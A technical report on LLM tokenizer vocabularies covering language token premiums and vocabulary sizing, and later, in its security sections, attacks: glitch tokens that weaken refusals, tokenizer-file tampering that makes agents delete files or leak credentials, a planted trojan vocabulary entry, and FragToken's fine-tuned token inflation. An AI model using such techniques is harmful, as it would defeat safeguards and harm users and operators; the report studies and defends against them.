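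A low premium doesn't always mean a low token count. French has a premium of 1.45 on the tokenizer of Anthropic's current Claude models, lower than on Qwen3's. The French articles still take about 122,000 tokens on the Claude tokenizer, compared with 71,000 on Tekken. The premium is low because the Claude tokenizer also splits English more finely. Prices per token are therefore not comparable between providers.

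Studies also define the premium differently. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a median premium of 1.88 for African languages on GPT-5's tokenizer, with 7.4 for Amharic and 8.92 for Bambara in the N'Ko script. Somide divides tokens per word in each language by tokens per word in English. Suppose an English sentence has 20 words and 24 tokens, and its Zulu translation has 12 words and 36 tokens. The Zulu version needs 1.5 times as many tokens, but Somide's formula divides 3 tokens per word by 1.2 and gives 2.5. The figures may therefore overstate how many extra tokens a language needs if it uses fewer words than English to say the same thing.

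Unknown tokens cause the opposite error. Some tokenizers replace text they can't represent with a single placeholder, which makes the token count look low. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) leaves out such results for the Brazilian model Tucano, whose tokenizer replaced up to half of some texts. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) lists a premium of 0.29 for Chinese on Google's T5 and suggests that T5's vocabulary includes many Chinese characters. But ordinary Chinese characters take three bytes, and the paper counts only ten three-byte characters in that vocabulary, so the low premium almost certainly comes from placeholders.

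### What refilling the slots could save

Replacing unused entries saves tokens only if the new strings are frequent. In byte-level BPE, each use of a merge rule shortens the text by one token, so a text of B bytes has

T = B − Σ_i f_i

tokens, where f_i is the number of times rule *i* applies. Rotaru (2026), in *NEUROGRAF v1*, used this formula to compare vocabularies for Romanian and English. In a billion characters of English web text, BPE had learned every merge that occurs at least 100 times by the time it reached 73,391 entries.

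In an English vocabulary the size of Llama 3's, each further entry would occur fewer than 100 times in a billion characters. Refilling 556 of Llama 3's slots would therefore save at most roughly 55,600 of about 200 million tokens, or 0.03%. The actual saving could be somewhat larger because part of Llama 3's vocabulary covers other languages.

Languages that the vocabulary covers poorly can gain more. Serval added 24,269 French entries to Qwen3's tokenizer, which lowered the French premium from 1.56 to 1.43, a saving of about 8%. A deployment for French and English could free about 45,000 of Qwen's rows under Singkul's script rule, more than enough for these entries. Serval calls his method simple, so a better choice of entries might save more.

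The largest gains per slot are likely in scripts that the tokenizer encodes byte by byte. Churchill and Skiena add one entry for each missing character, so a letter that took two or three tokens takes one. Unicode's main block for Khmer has 128 positions, so 556 slots would cover several scripts of that size. Each new entry needs a suitable vector before the model can use it. Churchill and Skiena derive these vectors, without further training, from the tokens that previously encoded the character. They report that the final internal states of Llama 3.2 1B are often similar before and after the change, which is weaker evidence than a test of the model's answers.

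A new tokenizer can redistribute the whole vocabulary. Rotaru's Romanian tokenizer has 80,000 entries, fewer than a third of Gemma's 256,000, but Gemma's needs 1.22 times as many tokens as Rotaru's to encode lightly filtered Romanian text. Phi-2's needs 1.57 times as many for the same text and 2.03 times as many for text with all the proper accents.

Serval's company built a French-English tokenizer of the same size as Tekken. In a final test on text he had not used to design it, it needed 11.5% fewer tokens than Tekken for French and 3.7% fewer for English. However, it needed 30% more for Spanish and 38% more for German. Such gains come mainly from taking entries away from other languages, not from removing unused entries.

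A modest share of a language in the tokenizer's training text may be enough. In another of Serval's experiments, all the tokenizers had 50,000 entries and were trained on the same total amount of French and English text. Raising the French share from 0% to 25% cut the premium from about 1.82 to 1.17. Raising it from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%.

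### Why larger vocabularies can improve a model

Rare entries are also a side effect of something useful. A larger vocabulary shortens text, so a model can learn from more text with the same computation. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, express the training cost as

C ≈ 6 (N + V·d) · H · f(V)

where N is the number of parameters outside the vocabulary, V the vocabulary size, *d* the row length, H the number of characters in the training text and f(V) the number of tokens per character. Adding entries raises V·d but lowers f(V). From their own tokenizers they estimate

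f(V) = 0.0064 (ln V)² − 0.1581 ln V + 1.2047

In a model with 2.87 billion parameters outside the vocabulary and 3,200 numbers in each vocabulary row, increasing the vocabulary from 32,000 to 43,000 entries increases the compute per token by 1.2% but reduces the number of tokens by 2.7%. Processing the same text therefore takes 1.6% less compute.

At some point, further entries save very little, and they occur too rarely for the model to learn them well. To find the best size, Tao and colleagues trained models with vocabularies of 4,000 to 96,000 entries. The ordinary loss can't compare them, because a model with more entries has more options to choose from. They therefore measured how much better each model predicts a token than its overall frequency does:

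L_u = −(1/T) Σ_i log [p(w_i | earlier tokens) / p(w_i)]

For a fixed amount of computation, the loss first fell and then rose as the vocabulary grew. The best number of vocabulary parameters increased roughly as N^0.83, where N is the number of parameters in the rest of the model, so larger models should have larger vocabularies, but the vocabulary should grow more slowly than the rest of the model. For Llama 2 70B, which has 32,000 entries, the fit predicts that the best vocabulary size is at least 216,000.

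As a test, they trained models of about 3 billion parameters with equal computation:

| Training data | Vocabularies compared | Average score on seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the ideal amount for the model's size | 32,000 and 24,000 | 43.2 and 43.9 |
| About the ideal amount | 32,000 and 35,000 | 47.9 and 48.5 |
| More than the ideal amount | 32,000 and 43,000 | 50.3 and 51.6 |

The predicted vocabulary size did better in every comparison, including the one where it was smaller than the alternative. The gains are small, and individual test results have standard errors of up to about two points. The prediction for Llama 2 70B also extrapolates far beyond the models trained in the study, and the calculation leaves out the computation needed to run a model after training.

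The first row fits Cognetta and colleagues' result that small translation models trained on little data did best with only 6,000 entries per language. A rare entry is worth having if the model sees it often enough to learn it, and how often the model sees it depends on both the vocabulary and the amount of training text.

None of this justifies entries that never occur. About 605,000 of the nominal 2 million entries in Rotaru's largest English vocabulary were duplicates. He settled on 80,000 entries for Romanian and used that size in all his models, so his work doesn't show how a different size would have affected their quality.

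## Judging the security risk

The security risk of a flawed vocabulary depends on whether an attacker can send text to the model, change the model or its tokenizer file, or only read the vocabulary. Some of the best-documented attacks on tokenizers don't involve unused entries, so removing those entries would not stop them.

### Unsafe answers to harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but a glitch token in the request may weaken the refusal. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs*, an overview by the security company HiddenLayer, shows an early example from TensorTrust, a game in which players attack and defend prompts. The example uses a glitch token against GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to HiddenLayer, such tokens can make a model stop processing its input early, reveal its system instructions or disregard its guidelines.

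For newer models, the most detailed figures come from the GlitchPatch study. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and inserted a random glitch token from that model's vocabulary into each request. Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to 30.9% of them, Qwen3.8 27B to 22.1% and Llama 3.1 70B to 17.3%, an average of 23.4%. Another language model judged the answers, and in a sample of 100 it agreed with two human annotators 93% of the time.

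The study gives no rate for the same requests without a glitch token. Models sometimes comply with harmful requests even without one, so the 23.4% alone doesn't show how much the tokens contributed.

The closest comparison is the 6.1% of answers that were still unsafe after the study's repair method replaced most of the glitch tokens with other tokens for the same text. Since the wording was identical, this suggests that the glitch tokens caused most of the unsafe answers. But this comparison can't replace the missing baseline, because the request still contains the odd string and an unusual tokenization can itself change a model's behaviour. The judge also disagreed with the annotators 7% of the time, which is about as large as the rate it was measuring.

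Even if the effect is real, it may have little to do with unused entries, because the study's broad definition of a glitch token includes many entries that the model probably saw often in training.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, by Tang and colleagues, reports a much higher average unsafe rate of 96.36% before repair. Its abstract gives no baseline for this figure either. GlitchPatch follows that paper's approach but picks its tokens at random, so the earlier test may have used tokens or phrasings chosen for their effect. The earlier paper also found that glitch tokens affect the separate moderation models that many services use to filter requests and answers, so a service can't assume that its filter will catch what the chat model lets through.

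An auditor can control for the effect of inserting any unusual word by sending each request in three versions: unchanged, with a rare but well-learned word inserted, and with the glitch token inserted. Suppose the model responds unsafely to 5%, 6% and 23% of these requests, respectively. The glitch token then raises the unsafe rate by 17 percentage points more than the ordinary word does. If the rates are instead 20%, 22% and 23%, the difference is only one point, and the main problem is that the model refuses unreliably even without the token.

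### Corrupted data and long answers

A glitch token can cause harm without a harmful request if a program relies on the model to reproduce a name, database field or variable exactly. On Tang and colleagues' practical tasks with glitch tokens, the average results for the five models were:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answer a question about something whose name contains the token | 43.7% |
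| Copy a sentence that contains the token | 39.5% |
| Complete program code that uses the token as a name | 52.6% |

In one example, a model described a fort-building game when asked about an icon library whose name was a glitch token. The test did not compare glitch tokens with ordinary ones, so some of the errors may have occurred because the tasks were hard.

Glitch tokens that appear by accident seem to do little damage on ordinary tasks. Across four standard benchmarks and ten models, 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token, from 0.6% for school mathematics to 7.6% for programming. When Tang and colleagues replaced the tokens in 489 of these cases, only seven results changed, five for the better and two for the worse.

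An attacker can put a glitch token where a model must copy text exactly, such as in a file name or customer record. An agent that misreads the name might change the wrong file. To prevent this, the surrounding program can give the model a short reference number for each file or record and look up the actual name itself.

Glitch tokens can also raise a provider's costs, since they made answers more than three times as long in Li and colleagues' tests. But an attacker doesn't need glitch tokens to get longer answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FragToken*, found that a fixed instruction to be verbose made a model's output 2.73 times as long. The two results come from different models and prompts, but they suggest that glitch tokens give an attacker little advantage. A limit on answer length contains both attacks. Special tokens are a more serious threat to availability, since Ding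 and colleagues showed that a single request can crash the serving program.

### Improbable bigrams

Partial UTF-8 entries, which contain only some of a character's bytes, can cause failures even when training covered them well. *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs in which one entry ends with the first part of a character and the next begins with the rest. In normal text, a partial entry can appear next to only a few others. Jang and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns to rely on those neighbours and fails when a partial entry appears next to an unfamiliar one.

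An improbable bigram is a pair of partial entries that the tokenizer can produce but that is very unlikely to appear in training text, for example because it mixes two writing systems. Llama 3.1's 1,224 partial entries can form about 71,000 valid pairs, and Command R's 2,956 can form almost 1.5 million.

To rule out under-trained entries as the cause, Jang and colleagues ranked the entries in each vocabulary by Land and Bartolo's weight indicators and discarded the lower half. They compared up to 100 improbable bigrams per model with pairs of complete entries that were about equally well trained. A pair counted as a failure only if the model couldn't repeat it in any of four prompts. They also tested the improbable bigrams with a tokenization that kept each character whole.

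| Model | Improbable bigrams | Ordinary pairs | Improbable bigrams, characters kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column supports Jang and colleagues' explanation in the case of Llama, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, because most of their failures disappeared even though the text was the same. EXAONE still failed on half of the strings, and Command R did slightly worse than before. Jang and colleagues couldn't explain the Command R result.

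An attacker only needs to be able to send text. Jang and colleagues suggest that someone could choose a username that an AI moderator can't reproduce, so that the moderator fails to act against the account. They did not test this scenario, and their experiments cover only repetition.

The bigrams could also reveal which model is behind an anonymous service, because each vocabulary has its own set of them. Land and Bartolo's results for Mistral Medium, whose failures pointed to Llama 2, show that a related method can work on a commercial model.

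To find this fault, an auditor has to test pairs of partial entries, including pairs in which both entries look well trained. Ranking single entries by their weights won't find it.

### An altered tokenizer file

The tokenizer usually comes with the model as a text file that assigns an ID to each string. Anyone who can edit this file can change what the model reads or what its users see without changing the weights. In *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, NVIDIA's security testers gave "deny" the ID of "allow", so when a user wrote "deny all unauthorized users", the model received "allow all unauthorized users". A similar edit can reverse a correct answer before the user sees it.

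Divyanshu (2026), in *Tokenizer Tampering*, demonstrated the consequences for agents in research for HiddenLayer. Each of three attacks changed one string in a tokenizer file:

- The agent's web requests passed through a server under the attacker's control.
- A harmless command to list files became a command to delete one.
- Every tool call came with a second one, which sent the system's stored passwords and access keys to the attacker.

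These demonstrations have no measured success rates, but the edit applies every time the model outputs the changed entry. Divyanshu reports that the method works with the common model formats SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF. Fine-tuning normally keeps the original vocabulary, so models derived from the altered one inherit the change. Tampering can also raise costs. Verma and Zhang warn in *When Tokenizers Drift* that a change in a tokenizer's behaviour can double or triple the number of tokens needed for the same text.

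The attacker needs write access to the published files, the user's stored copy or the process that builds the application. Unused entries don't help with this attack. The demonstrations change common entries because a change to a rare one would seldom have any effect.

Tokenizer checks can catch some edits. NVIDIA's example leaves two strings with the same ID and one ID with no string, which counting the strings for each ID would reveal. Divyanshu's edits replace short strings with much longer ones that the tokenizer probably can't rebuild as single entries, so they should fail the round-trip test. But if an attacker swaps the IDs of two words, every ID still has exactly one string, and the edit may pass the round-trip test.

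The more reliable defence is to compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file is edited, to that of a trusted copy. NVIDIA recommends checking the file's integrity when the program runs, because an attacker can change a file after an earlier check or make the program load a different one. If the model is a modified version of another, the trusted copy should come from the original developer, and someone has to review any intended differences. NVIDIA also advises logging token-level activity, since a log of the text alone may not show what the model received.

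### Entries planted in another model

Developers sometimes transfer vocabulary entries from one model, the donor, to another. The receiving model has no row for a new entry, so one method describes the entry's row in the donor as a mixture of rows that both models have, and then uses the same mixture in the receiving model:

e_new(donor) ≈ Σ_k a_k · e_k(donor)

e_new(receiver) = Σ_k a_k · e_k(receiver)

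Here e_k is the row of shared entry *k* and a_k is its share of the mixture. The two models' rows have different values, so a mixture that has no noticeable effect in the donor can have a strong effect in the receiver.

*The Trojan in the Vocabulary* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this with a single added entry. The entry has almost no effect on the donor, but the receiving model produces it frequently, which ruins the model's output. In the experiments, the attack still worked after fine-tuning and after merging with other weights. The entry's row was designed to avoid tests for unusual rows.

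The attacker has to publish a donor model and wait for someone to use its vocabulary. An auditor who examines only the donor may mistake the malicious entry for a harmless unused one, so the weight ranking and prompting tests have to cover the combined model as well. Generating several hundred ordinary answers can also show whether any new entry appears far more often than expected from its text.

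### FragToken makes ordinary text more expensive

FragToken trains a model to write ordinary text in more, smaller tokens than the tokenizer would use, which doesn't require unused entries. In the toy vocabulary, for example, the model could write "fez" as "f", "e" and "z". The user sees the same word, but the model has to run three times instead of once.

The attacker in this scenario is a contractor who fine-tunes a model for a company. The contractor leaves the tokenizer file unchanged and needs no access after delivery. Wang and colleagues measure the effect with the token inflation ratio:

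TIR = (1/N) Σ_i |z_i| / |E(D(z_i))|

where N is the number of answers, z_i is the token sequence the model wrote, D decodes it to text and E encodes that text in the usual way. A normal model has a ratio of about 1.

The first attempt, before FragToken, split the training answers into the smallest possible tokens. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's ratio to 4.11, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84.5% to 58.0%, a drop that a customer would notice. FragToken splits the text less finely and trains the model on its own earlier answers.

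| Model | Inflation ratio | Average accuracy, before and after | Mathematics accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 81.9%, 80.4% | 84.5%, 78.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.99 | 68.7%, 75.4% | 81.7%, 78.7% |
| Falcon3 7B | 2.09 | 83.6%, 82.1% | 88.7%, 83.9% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 2.23 | 82.3%, 81.6% | 79.9%, 74.7% |

Every model loses three to six percentage points of accuracy in mathematics, though Wang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minor. OLMo's average rises mainly because its score on one science test went from 50.6% to 71.2%.

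In a separate test with 50 ordinary requests, generation took 2.44 times as long, although the visible answers were about 10% shorter. Most attacks that lengthen answers affect only the attacker's own requests, but FragToken affects every customer's, so a large amount of normal traffic doesn't reduce the average slowdown.

The defences in the study look for strange prompts or repetitive output. Together they flagged 18% of FragToken's answers and 22% of the original model's, so they did not detect it. None of them compares the number of tokens with the text. A company that runs the model itself can log the token IDs, re-encode each answer and calculate the inflation ratio. A delivered model with a ratio near 2 would be easy to recognise.

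Customers of a hosted model often can't make this check, because they don't see the actual token sequence. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* points out that per-token pricing gives a provider a financial reason to report a longer sequence than its model generated.

Some evidence suggests that token inflation occurs in practice. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) audited 15 live services and found behaviour consistent with provider-side inflation in seven. The audit covers several ways of increasing billable output, so it doesn't show that anyone uses FragToken. It also doesn't prove that any provider inflated output intentionally.

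### What rare entries reveal about training data

Anyone can read a published vocabulary, and its strings sometimes point directly to their source. Examples include the Reddit usernames in GPT-2's vocabulary and the gambling phrases in GPT-4o's. Rare entries also let people test whether a particular collection of text, such as a website, was in the tokenizer's training data.

The test works because BPE creates an entry for a string only if it appears often enough. Suppose the cutoff is 1,000 occurrences, and a string appears 80 times on one website and 950 times elsewhere. The string becomes an entry only if the developer included that website. A string that appears 50,000 times elsewhere becomes an entry either way, so its entry is not evidence that the developer included the site.

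Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, trained their own tokenizers with and without a given dataset. They then compared these vocabularies with the target's, looking at entries distinctive of the dataset. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, also train comparison tokenizers but give more weight to how often the dataset uses rare entries. Their main measure is

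r_K = (tokens in the dataset that are rare entries) / (all tokens in the dataset)

An entry is rare if at most K of the comparison vocabularies contain it. If r_K is much higher for the target tokenizer than for comparison tokenizers trained without the dataset, the target was probably trained on the dataset.

Jain and colleagues tested this on 4,133 English-language websites, half of them from the target tokenizer's training data. In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen site from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detection rate is the share of training sites the attacker finds when wrongly flagging 1% of the other sites.

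| Vocabulary size | AUC, Jain and colleagues | AUC, Tong and colleagues | Detection rate, Jain and colleagues | Detection rate, Tong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.750 | 0.693 | 23.5% | 26.8% |
| 140,000 | 0.816 | 0.736 | 27.0% | 29.7% |
| 200,000 | 0.875 | 0.771 | 36.8% | 34.6% |

Larger vocabularies reveal more because they include rarer strings. The newer method has a better AUC at every size and needs 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers instead of 96. But Tong and colleagues' method finds more sites at the 1% limit when the vocabulary is smaller.

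The reliability of a positive result also depends on the share of tested sites that were in the training data. In this benchmark half of them were, so at the best detection rate about 97% of positive results would be correct. If only one site in a hundred had been included, about 27% would be correct. An attacker who already has reason to suspect a particular site can therefore trust a positive result much more than someone who tests a long list.

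Jain and colleagues also tested four defences, one of them at two strengths, against attackers who know about the defence and adjust their method:

| Defence | Best AUC against it |
|---|---|
| Remove entries distinctive of the training sites | 0.694 |
| Remove entries that occur fewer than 64 times | 0.761 |
| Remove entries that occur fewer than 256 times | About 0.591 |
| Randomise the order of BPE merges | 0.710 to 0.712 |
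| Limit each site's contribution | 0.725 |

Removing rare entries to reduce waste doesn't reliably hide the training data. The first defence reduced the AUC of an unadjusted attack to 0.548, but removing entries also changes how the tokenizer splits text from the affected sites, and an adjusted attack can detect this. The 256-occurrence limit brought attack performance closest to guessing, but it removed roughly 115,000 entries.

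The attacker needs a copy of the suspected text, other similar text and knowledge of how the developer trained the tokenizer. The method can't recover text the attacker doesn't already have. Jain and colleagues studied only BPE and one collection of websites, and did not test defences that add random noise to the counts during tokenizer training.

A positive result also applies only to the tokenizer's training text, and the model may have trained on different data, as GPT-J did. An entry shows that its string was common in the tokenizer's text. If the weights are open, a reader can then check the entry's embedding row, where a well-trained row suggests that the model saw the string too.

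Lennart Finke's 2025 LessWrong post, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, discusses this kind of leak in OpenAI's open model. Miyashita's results for GPT-OSS-120B show what the weights can add. Many Chinese gambling phrases scored only slightly above the reserved entries, so the model seems to have been trained on little text containing them, although they were evidently common in the text used to build the tokenizer. As with GPT-4o, a possible explanation is that OpenAI filtered the data between building the tokenizer and training the model, but the weights can't confirm this.

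### Ranking the risks for a deployment

An auditor can start by ruling out attacks that require access an attacker couldn't plausibly get, then rank the rest by the worst outcome they could cause. That depends mainly on what the model is allowed to do. For example, an altered word that may only confuse a reader in a chat window can delete data when it appears in a command. If two risks seem equally serious, the better-documented one comes first, unless an attacker could achieve the same result more easily without the tokenizer.

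| Risk | Access needed | Depends on unused entries? | Seen outside experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | Sending text | Partly, since many glitch tokens are well trained | Yes, against GPT-3.5 Turbo in a public game |
| Corrupted data | Sending text | Partly | Users have seen misread strings since 2023, but the evidence of harm in tools comes from tests |
| Improbable bigrams | Sending text | No | No, only in tests of open models |
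| Altered tokenizer file | Changing the file | No | No, only in demonstrations |
| Planted entry | Supplying a donor model | No, it relies on an entry the attacker adds | No, only in experiments |
| FragToken | Fine-tuning the model | No | No, though seven live services showed signs of other or unknown token inflation |
| Training-data leakage | Reading the vocabulary | It relies on rare entries, whether used or not | Yes for revealing strings in released vocabularies; the membership tests are experiments |

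For a public chatbot without tools, unsafe answers are the first risk to consider, because any user can send text. The auditor should run the test with controls before spending money on a repair. If plain requests already produce many unsafe answers, improving the refusals matters more than fixing individual tokens.

The priorities are different for a coding agent that runs a downloaded model and can execute commands. An altered tokenizer file comes first. The evidence for this risk consists of demonstrations, but one edit could expose every password the agent can read, and checking the file's hash takes seconds. Copying errors come next, especially in file names and other text that outsiders can choose.

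A company that hires someone else to fine-tune its model should add the inflation ratio to its acceptance tests. Leakage may be the most serious risk for a developer who builds a tokenizer from private or licensed text. The developer should assess that risk before release, because nobody can recall a vocabulary that others have downloaded.

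## Repairing a model already in use

Retraining a finished model with a better tokenizer is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to deal with its glitch tokens. These differ mainly in how much of the model they touch:

| Repair | What changes | What the repairer must control |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The text, or whether the model receives it | The text |
| Replacing token IDs (GlitchPatch) | The token sequence the model reads | The step between tokenizer and model |
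| Editing rows (GlitchEdit) | The input rows of glitch tokens | The weights |
| Correcting activations (GlitchProber) | Internal values while the model runs | The program that runs the model |
| Gated adapter (GlitchCleaner) | Extra weights in some layers | The weights, the program and a training run |

Providers often run a fixed version of a model that they have already tested. Tang and colleagues argue that any change to the model requires more testing, so a repair that leaves it unchanged is easier to deploy and undo.

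### Filtering the input

A filter tokenizes each request and compares the IDs with a list of glitch tokens. If any match, it rejects the request or asks the user to rephrase it. Customers who can only send text to a closed model can search for the tokens' strings instead, but this also blocks text in which the tokenizer would have split the string into harmless tokens.

A filter for glitch tokens needs a short list. In two of the collections that Li and colleagues searched, glitch tokens by their broad definition made up a little over 2% of all tokens. If these were spread evenly, the probability that a 100-token message contains at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Filtering is more practical with a list like the 556 entries that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B.

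Changing the text automatically avoids rejections but can cause new errors. In Tang and colleagues' example, the name of the icon library, "fortawesome", is a single glitch token. When the name was written with a space, as "fort awesome", the model described the library correctly. But adding a space in a file name or a line of code produces a different name, so this fix is only safe in ordinary prose.

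### Why deleting a merge rule fails

Another approach is to keep the text but encode it as different tokens. In the toy vocabulary, deleting the rule fe + z would make the tokenizer encode "fez" as "fe" and "z". This might fix the problem if "fez" were a glitch token and its parts were not.

Tang and colleagues tried this on two models by deleting the last merge rule of every glitch token at once. They then repeated their three-task test on the whole vocabulary.

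| Model | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Glitch tokens in the vocabulary, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.82% | 9.73% | 17.17%, 18.91% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 40.73% | 6.48% | 11.86%, 12.74% |

Llama has almost five times as many normal tokens as glitch tokens, so the deletions fixed about 8,100 entries and broke about 10,300.

The damage occurs because BPE builds long entries out of shorter ones. In Qwen3.8, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also uses it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails the test on a word it handled correctly before.

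Also deleting the rules for a token's parts splits the token more finely but doesn't solve this. Llama's fix rate fell to 33.14% at the second level and rose to 37.84% at the third, while Qwen's peaked at 44.23% at the second level. The damage to normal tokens grew with each level in both models.

Deleting an entry's merge rule does not stop Llama 3's tokenizer from producing that entry when it matches a whole piece of text and `ignore_merges` is on. With that setting, the tokenizer looks for each piece in the vocabulary before applying merge rules, and the entry is still there.

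A program can avoid the collateral damage by leaving the rules unchanged and replacing only the glitch token's ID after tokenization. But when Tang and colleagues replaced glitch tokens with their last two parts, they fixed only 38% to 44% of them in three models. Splitting the tokens into single characters or bytes fixed 48% to 54%, even with no limit on the number of tokens. Using one splitting rule for every glitch token therefore leaves about half of them broken.

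### How GlitchPatch chooses a split

GlitchPatch chooses a split for each glitch token separately, by testing how the model behaves with it. The search takes place before deployment:

1. The tool lists the ways to build the token's string from normal tokens, meaning those that passed the three-task test. A split may add at most eight tokens.
2. It ranks these candidates with a cheap score and keeps the best eight.
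3. It puts each remaining candidate into complete prompts. The candidate must pass three check tests, one each for repeating, spelling and counting. Twelve more prompts, the selection probes, then determine its utility.
4. It takes the candidate with the highest utility, provided that this is above 0.05, and tries it on four new prompts, the calibration probes. If the candidate fails any of them, the original token stays.
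5. It stores each successful split in a table that lists the glitch token's ID and the IDs that replace it.

If the best candidate fails in step 4, the tool doesn't try the second-best. Otherwise, it could keep trying candidates until one passed by luck.

The candidates don't have to follow the merge rules. If the toy vocabulary contains "no" and "now", then "now" can become "no" + "w", "n" + "ow" or "n" + "o" + "w". Undoing the merges of "now" gives only the first and last. When Tang and colleagues restricted the search to splits made by undoing merges, the fix rate on Qwen3.8 27B fell from 87.50% to 73.82%.

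The ranking in step 2 uses three extra prompts to estimate how often the model fails on each part *v* and on each pair of neighbouring parts. For a split *p* into parts v₁, v₂ and so on, with Δ added tokens, the score is

J(p) = Σ f(v_j) + 0.5 Σ f(v_j−1, v_j) + 0.02 Δ

where f is the share of failures and a lower score is better. Suppose a two-token split has one part that fails one prompt in three, and the pair fails equally often. Its score is 0.333 + 0.167 + 0.02 = 0.52. A three-token split with no failures scores 0.04, so it ranks higher despite being longer.

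The utility in step 3 compares the split with the original token:

U = N_fix / m − κ · N_reg / m₊ − λ · Δ / B

Here m is the number of selection probes (12), and m₊ is the number that the original token passes. N_fix is the number of failed probes that the split fixes, and N_reg is the number of passed probes that it breaks. B is the maximum number of added tokens (8). The default weights are κ = 2 and λ = 0.02.

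Take a glitch token that passes 3 of the 12 probes, and a split into three tokens, which adds two. If the split fixes 8 of the 9 failures and breaks nothing, its utility is

U = 8/12 − 2 × 0/3 − 0.02 × 2/8 ≈ 0.66

If it also breaks one of the three passed probes, the utility becomes

U = 8/12 − 2 × 1/3 − 0.02 × 2/8 ≈ −0.005

The tool rejects the second split, even though it would raise the number of passed probes from 3 to 10. The fewer probes the original token passes, the more each broken probe lowers the score. With κ = 1, this split would score 0.33 and qualify. In practice, the choice of κ matters little, since changing it from 1 to 2 raised the fix rate on Qwen3.8 27B only from 87.18% to 87.50%.

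At run time, the tokenizer encodes the text as usual. A small program then looks up each ID in the table and replaces the ones it finds. The new sequence decodes to the same text. If the table has no entry for a glitch token, the model receives the original ID.

### Why a model can read a split token

The replacement is a non-canonical tokenization, a token sequence that decodes to the right text but that the tokenizer would not produce. Models rarely see such sequences in training, so they may not understand them.

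*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 benchmarks by splitting the whole prompt in unusual ways. The table shows how much of its normal performance each of three chat models kept.

| Model | Random finer splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Finer splits generally did more harm. GlitchPatch changes only a few tokens in a prompt, so it should disturb the model less than these tests did.

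Base models do much worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave base models prompts split into characters, the models wrote text full of errors such as "Yoou" and "haviin", although some answers still related to the question. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both kinds of model read the unusual splits as misspellings. A base model continues in the same style, while a chat model has learned to answer in its own turn and doesn't have to copy the style of the request. Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch only with the developers' chat templates, so their results may not hold for base models or for applications that continue a text.

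The effect also varies by language. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, found that Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its performance under non-canonical tokenization, averaged over the languages tested, while Qwen3 8B lost 11.4% and Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9%. The losses were largest in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many tokens. Tang and colleagues report fix rates by model and not by language, so a provider with users in such languages should test them separately. Ghosh and Jyothi reduced the losses by fine-tuning on varied tokenizations, and fine-tuning on English alone also helped other languages. But fine-tuning changes the weights, which GlitchPatch is meant to avoid.

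Splitting can even improve answers about ordinary words. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B counted letters correctly 73.5% of the time when given single characters, compared with 66.5% when given normal tokens. Some of GlitchPatch's success on spelling and counting may therefore come from separating the letters rather than from avoiding a poorly learned token. The separation can't explain most of its results, however, because GlitchPatch also fixed 82.2% of the tokens that failed the repetition task.

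### Repairs inside the model

GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes the input row of each glitch token and needs no training. It mixes the row with those of nearby normal tokens. In its simplest form, such a mixture is

e_new = (1 − a) · e_old + a · e_neighbours

where e_neighbours is the average of the neighbours' rows. For the comparison with GlitchPatch, Tang and colleagues tried values of the mixing weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with one to ten neighbours, and kept the original row if no mixture improved the model's behaviour.

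If a row was never trained, its neighbours are close to it by chance, not because their meanings are similar. Mixing in their rows can make the later layers process the token like a normal one, but it can't add information about the token's text. This may be why GlitchEdit is better at preventing unsafe answers than at restoring correct ones. In a model with tied embeddings, the edit also changes the output row, which changes how likely the model is to generate the token.

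GlitchProber repairs a model by changing values in its feed-forward units while it runs, without changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues first record these values for a sample of normal tokens. They look for units that are active for more than 99% of the tokens and units that are active for none. When the input contains a glitch token, the tool adds β to the values of the first group and divides those of the second by α. With β = 1.5 and α = 4, for example, a value of 0.2 that should be high becomes 1.7, and a value of 3.2 that should be low becomes 0.8.

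These fixed amounts repaired an average of 36.79% of glitch tokens in five models, and amounts calculated for each model repaired 50.06%. In Llama 2 7B, the tool changes layers 19 to 28 of 32, because corrections very close to the output made the repair less effective.

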